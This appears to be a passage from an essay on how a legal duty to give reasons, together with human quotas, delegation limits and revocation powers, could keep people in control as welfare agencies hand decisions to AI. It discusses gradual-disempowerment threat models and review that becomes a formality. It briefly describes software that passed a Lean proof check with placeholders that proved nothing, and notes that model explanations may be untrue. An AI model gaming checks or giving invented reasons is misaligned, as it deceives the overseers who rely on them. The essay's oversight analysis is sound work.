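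The point does not depend on why the people disappear, though Park is arguing for research money and the universities were responding to budget trouble as well as to AI. A machine can supply a proof, but understanding it is a skill that takes years to learn and that nobody can revive from books alone. Kulveit and colleagues predict a similar loss across the economy, because people and firms stop investing in skills they expect machines to take over. Those skills may then be gone before machines are good enough to replace them.

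Reasons also leave a record that other people can challenge. If forty claimants from one district receive letters that give the same weak reason, a journalist or a member of parliament can notice, whereas a list of forty scores below a cut-off would show only that the claims failed. The record may also influence later AI systems. Caputo's *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) compares precedent, which carries past judgments into new cases, with a model's training data. As long as people write most of the reasons, later systems will learn partly from what people thought.

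A duty to give reasons would also slow the replacement of caseworkers by AI. If an agency's AI system produces only a score, the agency cannot dismiss its caseworkers, because nobody would be left to write the letters explaining its decisions. It would have to wait for a better system or reorganize its work to decide each claim on findings it can state. The delay would give the public time to discover problems while there are still people who can fix them.

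Finally, the duty to give reasons gives officials grounds to refuse unlawful orders. Suppose a minister tells a caseworker to reject everyone from one district. She has to put a reason in each letter, and if she gives the true one, a tribunal will overturn the decision. She can therefore tell the minister that she has no lawful reason to give, which is easier than telling him that his order offends her conscience.

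This argument does not depend on whether the network makes more mistakes than people, so it strengthens premise 1 of the numbered argument even where accuracy counts against that premise. It also expands what the claimant cannot waive, because other citizens need the agency to keep people who can judge reasons.

### Reasons that nobody examines

Each of these benefits depends on reason-giving requiring human effort, which it no longer does. Within minutes, a language model could write a letter for everyone in the minister's district, each citing a different weakness in that person's file, and most files have some weakness. Inventing respectable reasons used to take many officials' time and require their silence. If software writes the letters, the caseworker may never have to say that she has no lawful reason.

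People who are supposed to check AI drafts may not do so. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) compares AI drafting to a practice in Ming dynasty China, where secretaries attached proposed replies to the documents that reached the emperor. A single polished draft is hard to reject because the official then has to come up with an alternative from scratch. The official ends up approving drafts without scrutiny, but still takes the blame when one is wrong.

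Park describes an almost literal case of reasons that satisfy a rule but explain nothing. A research team used software to translate the Erdős disproof into Lean, the program that checks proofs. Lean's library lacked some of the mathematics the proof relied on, and the software filled the gap with placeholders that passed the checks but proved nothing. Noticing this required people who understood the mathematics.

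Comparing reviewers' time with their caseload can show when review has become a formality. Suppose the agency refuses half of its 10,000 claims a year and employs three reviewers, who together have 4,800 hours a year to review the refusals. That leaves about 58 minutes per refusal, for files that caseworkers used to spend five hours on. The reviewers must either skim the files or read only what the system has picked out for them.

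Caputo suggests looking for officials who approve recommendations faster than they could read them. How often they override the system is less informative when the system is accurate. If only one in 100 of its recommended refusals is wrong, even a perfect reviewer will approve 100 in a row more than a third of the time. The agency could learn more by slipping in refusals it knows to be wrong, since a reviewer who approves twenty of them is not reviewing the cases. Airports similarly add images of fake weapons to luggage X-rays to keep screeners alert.

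Competition is harder to deal with. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on human oversight to lose business to firms that do not, and states to face similar pressure from their rivals. The more a rule costs, the stronger the incentive to get round it. If only some countries limit AI, the most powerful economies may end up as those where people have the least influence. Kulveit and colleagues therefore regard such limits mostly as stopgaps.

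This objection is strongest for armies and financial markets, where slow decisions can be disastrous. It is weaker for disability claims, because no country falls behind its rivals by taking an extra month to decide them. The pressure on a welfare agency comes mainly from its budget, and a legislature can resist that pressure if voters care enough. A duty to give reasons may therefore last longest in courts and public services.

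*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) is more pessimistic, arguing that neither legal norms nor officials can hold the power of AI to account. That seems too strong today, because the Dutch regulator identified a company responsible for Uber's software and fined it, although Uber has appealed. Kolt identifies a narrower gap, which is that the companies that develop AI agents could direct them to enforce some laws and ignore others. A right to reasons would help people the agents punished, but nobody is notified when a law isn't enforced.

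The duty also misses changes that no single decision reveals. In its first year with AI, the agency might let a system summarise medical letters. The next year the system might suggest findings, then draft the refusals, and finally summarise the appeals for the tribunal. Every claimant could get a true and readable letter without being told that the number of caseworkers had fallen from 31 to three. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how such changes could reinforce themselves. Institutions treat human judgement as an expensive bottleneck and delegate more of it, people lose the skill to contest the results, and after that nobody can reverse the delegation, even though citizens can still vote.

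The duty to give reasons also does not make a government need its citizens' taxes or their willingness to serve in the army. A government that needed neither could repeal the duty and face little resistance. At best, then, reason-giving slows the loss of control while people still have the power to do something about it.

### The hope that AI makes government easier to check

People had trouble understanding their governments long before AI. During a technical pollution case at the US Supreme Court in the 1980s, Justice John Paul Stevens admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." Caputo thinks American law has faced the same dilemma since the 1880s. Modern problems need expert agencies, but judges and legislators cannot understand the experts' work, so they check whether an agency followed the right procedure. The procedures have also become impossible to understand. A recent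 change to one number in an air-quality standard took three years, drew 700,000 comments and came with a 200-page explanation.

Caputo thinks AI could make such decisions much easier to understand. It could help claimants with their own cases, and show a legislator's staff which assumptions produced a cost estimate and how different assumptions would change it. The same tools would help against the dishonest minister. An adviser's software could compare all 5,000 refusal letters and find in an afternoon that one district had done unusually badly, whatever the stated reasons.

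Caputo does not want courts to rely solely on a model's explanations, which may be untrue or may discourage appeals. Caputo proposes that agencies keep a "Model and System Dossier" on each AI system, recording its purpose, data, test results, changes and responsible officials. If independent auditors had checked the system against set standards, a court would presume that the technical side of the decision was reasonable. Claimants could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias the auditors had missed. An update that substantially changed the results or the factors behind them would require public notice.

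These auditing proposals would probably catch many faults that letters of reasons miss, but they give less assurance that people would stay in control. The judge would rely on the auditor, and the auditor would rely on tests that AI systems might design and run. Kulveit and colleagues warn that review of AI decisions may itself come to depend on more AI. A minister or a supplier may also find it easier to influence a few auditors than a large staff of caseworkers.

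Caputo says his plan depends on the cost of oversight growing more slowly than the complexity of what people oversee. Otherwise, he says, the dossier will be one more layer of paperwork. That is a fair test, but nobody has run it yet. He also concedes that AI cannot make legislators want to supervise agencies.

Caputo's earlier paper *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) draws lessons from administrative law for using AI systems to help govern AI. Legislatures and courts already supervise agencies that know more than they do. They delegate power for limited purposes under a clear principle, and can withhold some matters from agencies. An agency must consider the whole record, give its true reasons instead of inventing plausible ones afterwards, and let the public comment on proposed rules. Caputo would hold AI systems to similar duties. For example, an AI system could propose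 the risk level at which a company must test its models more thoroughly, and a person accountable for the decision could accept or reject the proposal.

The duty to consider the whole record suits AI, since a language model can read every page of a file and a tribunal can test whether a particular letter made a difference. The duty to give true reasons is harder to enforce, as the earlier experiments on models' explanations showed. The comparison with agencies also leaves out the officials who object or talk to journalists. If an AI system replaces those officials, the legal duties may remain the same, but the people who exposed breaches will be gone.

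### Whether people would notice

If the public noticed it was losing control, it might demand safeguards before it was too late. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested how people react to descriptions of AI in public administration. They recruited 1,201 people in Britain and analysed answers from 1,198. Each participant read three short texts, about tax, welfare and bail, and answered the same questions after each one.

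The researchers randomly varied who did the work. In one version human officials did it, and in another an AI system did it with clear benefits. Three other versions described the same benefits but added a warning. The first warned that the government would come to depend on AI and lose human skills, the second that people might not be able to challenge decisions properly, and the third that the system was opaque and raised privacy concerns.

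Reading about the benefits of AI raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71. It also raised people's sense that they were losing control, from 4.14 to about 4.5 on a seven-point scale. Warnings about dependence or opacity raised it to 5.43, and a warning about decisions that were hard to challenge raised it to 5.36. All three warnings lowered trust below the level for human officials. After a warning, between 66 and 71 per cent of people wanted the state to use less AI.

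A government that monitored only trust could therefore miss that its citizens felt less in control. Wuttke and colleagues call this danger "failure by success", because early gains in efficiency may lead governments to use more AI before its drawbacks appear. But the experiment measured how people felt just after reading a paragraph, and people can feel in control of an institution that ignores them. The opacity warning also mentioned privacy, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of missing reasons. None of the versions offered people reasons for decisions, so the study can't show whether reasons would restore their sense of control.

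The participants reacted most strongly when somebody told them about the risks. A real agency has little incentive to include such a warning in its letters, so the law would have to require it to report what it has handed over to AI systems.

### What the duty would need, and the alternatives

To work as a safeguard, a duty to give reasons has to cover changes in how the agency works as well as the letters explaining its decisions. The agency would have to justify handing another stage of its work to AI to the legislature before doing so. Each year it would publish how many claims people had decided from scratch, how long reviewers had spent on each file and how many staff could still do the work without the system. Kulveit and colleagues propose similar measurements, including the complexity of legislation and the extent of AI's role in legal processes. Caputo's rule on notice of major updates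 could also cover major staff cuts.

An official who signs a refusal should be able to defend it before a tribunal without consulting the AI system, and the law should protect the official's job if they decline to sign. If the tribunal rejects the stated reason, the agency should have to decide the claim again. Tribunals and advisers also need AI tools from different suppliers than the agency uses, since otherwise the same model could both write the reasons and assess them.

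Other safeguards aim at the same danger, and each of them can lose its point in its own way.

| Safeguard | What it preserves | How it becomes empty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duty to give reasons | Grounds that people can challenge | AI writes reasons that nobody examines |
| Limit on delegation | A responsible person for certain decisions | That person signs whatever the system proposes |
| Power to revoke | The option of switching the system off | Nobody is left to do the work |
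| Human quota | Skills and staff | People do work that has no effect |

Limits on delegation are the simplest safeguards to state. European judges' associations endorsed one in the Ljubljana Statement of May 2025, which holds that AI should never replace human judges. Such a limit prevents the most obvious loss of control, but a judge could comply with it and still always adopt the system's draft. This is harder to hide if she has to defend her reasons in her own words.

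A power to revoke is of little use unless people can take over the work. The agency could rehearse by working without the network for two weeks each year, as hospitals test their emergency generators. It would learn how large the backlog would be and which skills its staff had lost.

A quota would keep some of those skills. If the law required people to decide a tenth of the claims from scratch, the work would take 5,000 hours, or about three caseworkers. At the error rates in the earlier example, 25 per cent for clerks and 16 per cent for the network, they would make 90 more mistakes on those 1,000 claims than the network. The agency could reduce the number of mistakes by having the network decide the same claims separately and reviewing those on which the two disagreed, which would also audit the network.

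If the agency then had to switch the network off, three caseworkers would need ten years to clear one year's claims. But if each could train two recruits a year, and each recruit could do the same the year after, there would be 27 caseworkers after two years, nearly enough to run the agency. An agency that had kept no caseworkers would have nobody to train the recruits.

Quotas and reasons therefore support each other. Caseworkers who decide claims themselves are better at recognising a bad reason in a draft, and a duty to give real reasons ensures that the agency needs their judgement. Together they would be a small burden for a welfare agency but could be a much larger one for an army or a financial regulator. In those institutions, as Kulveit and colleagues argue, a country could hardly keep them for long unless its rivals agreed to the same limits.
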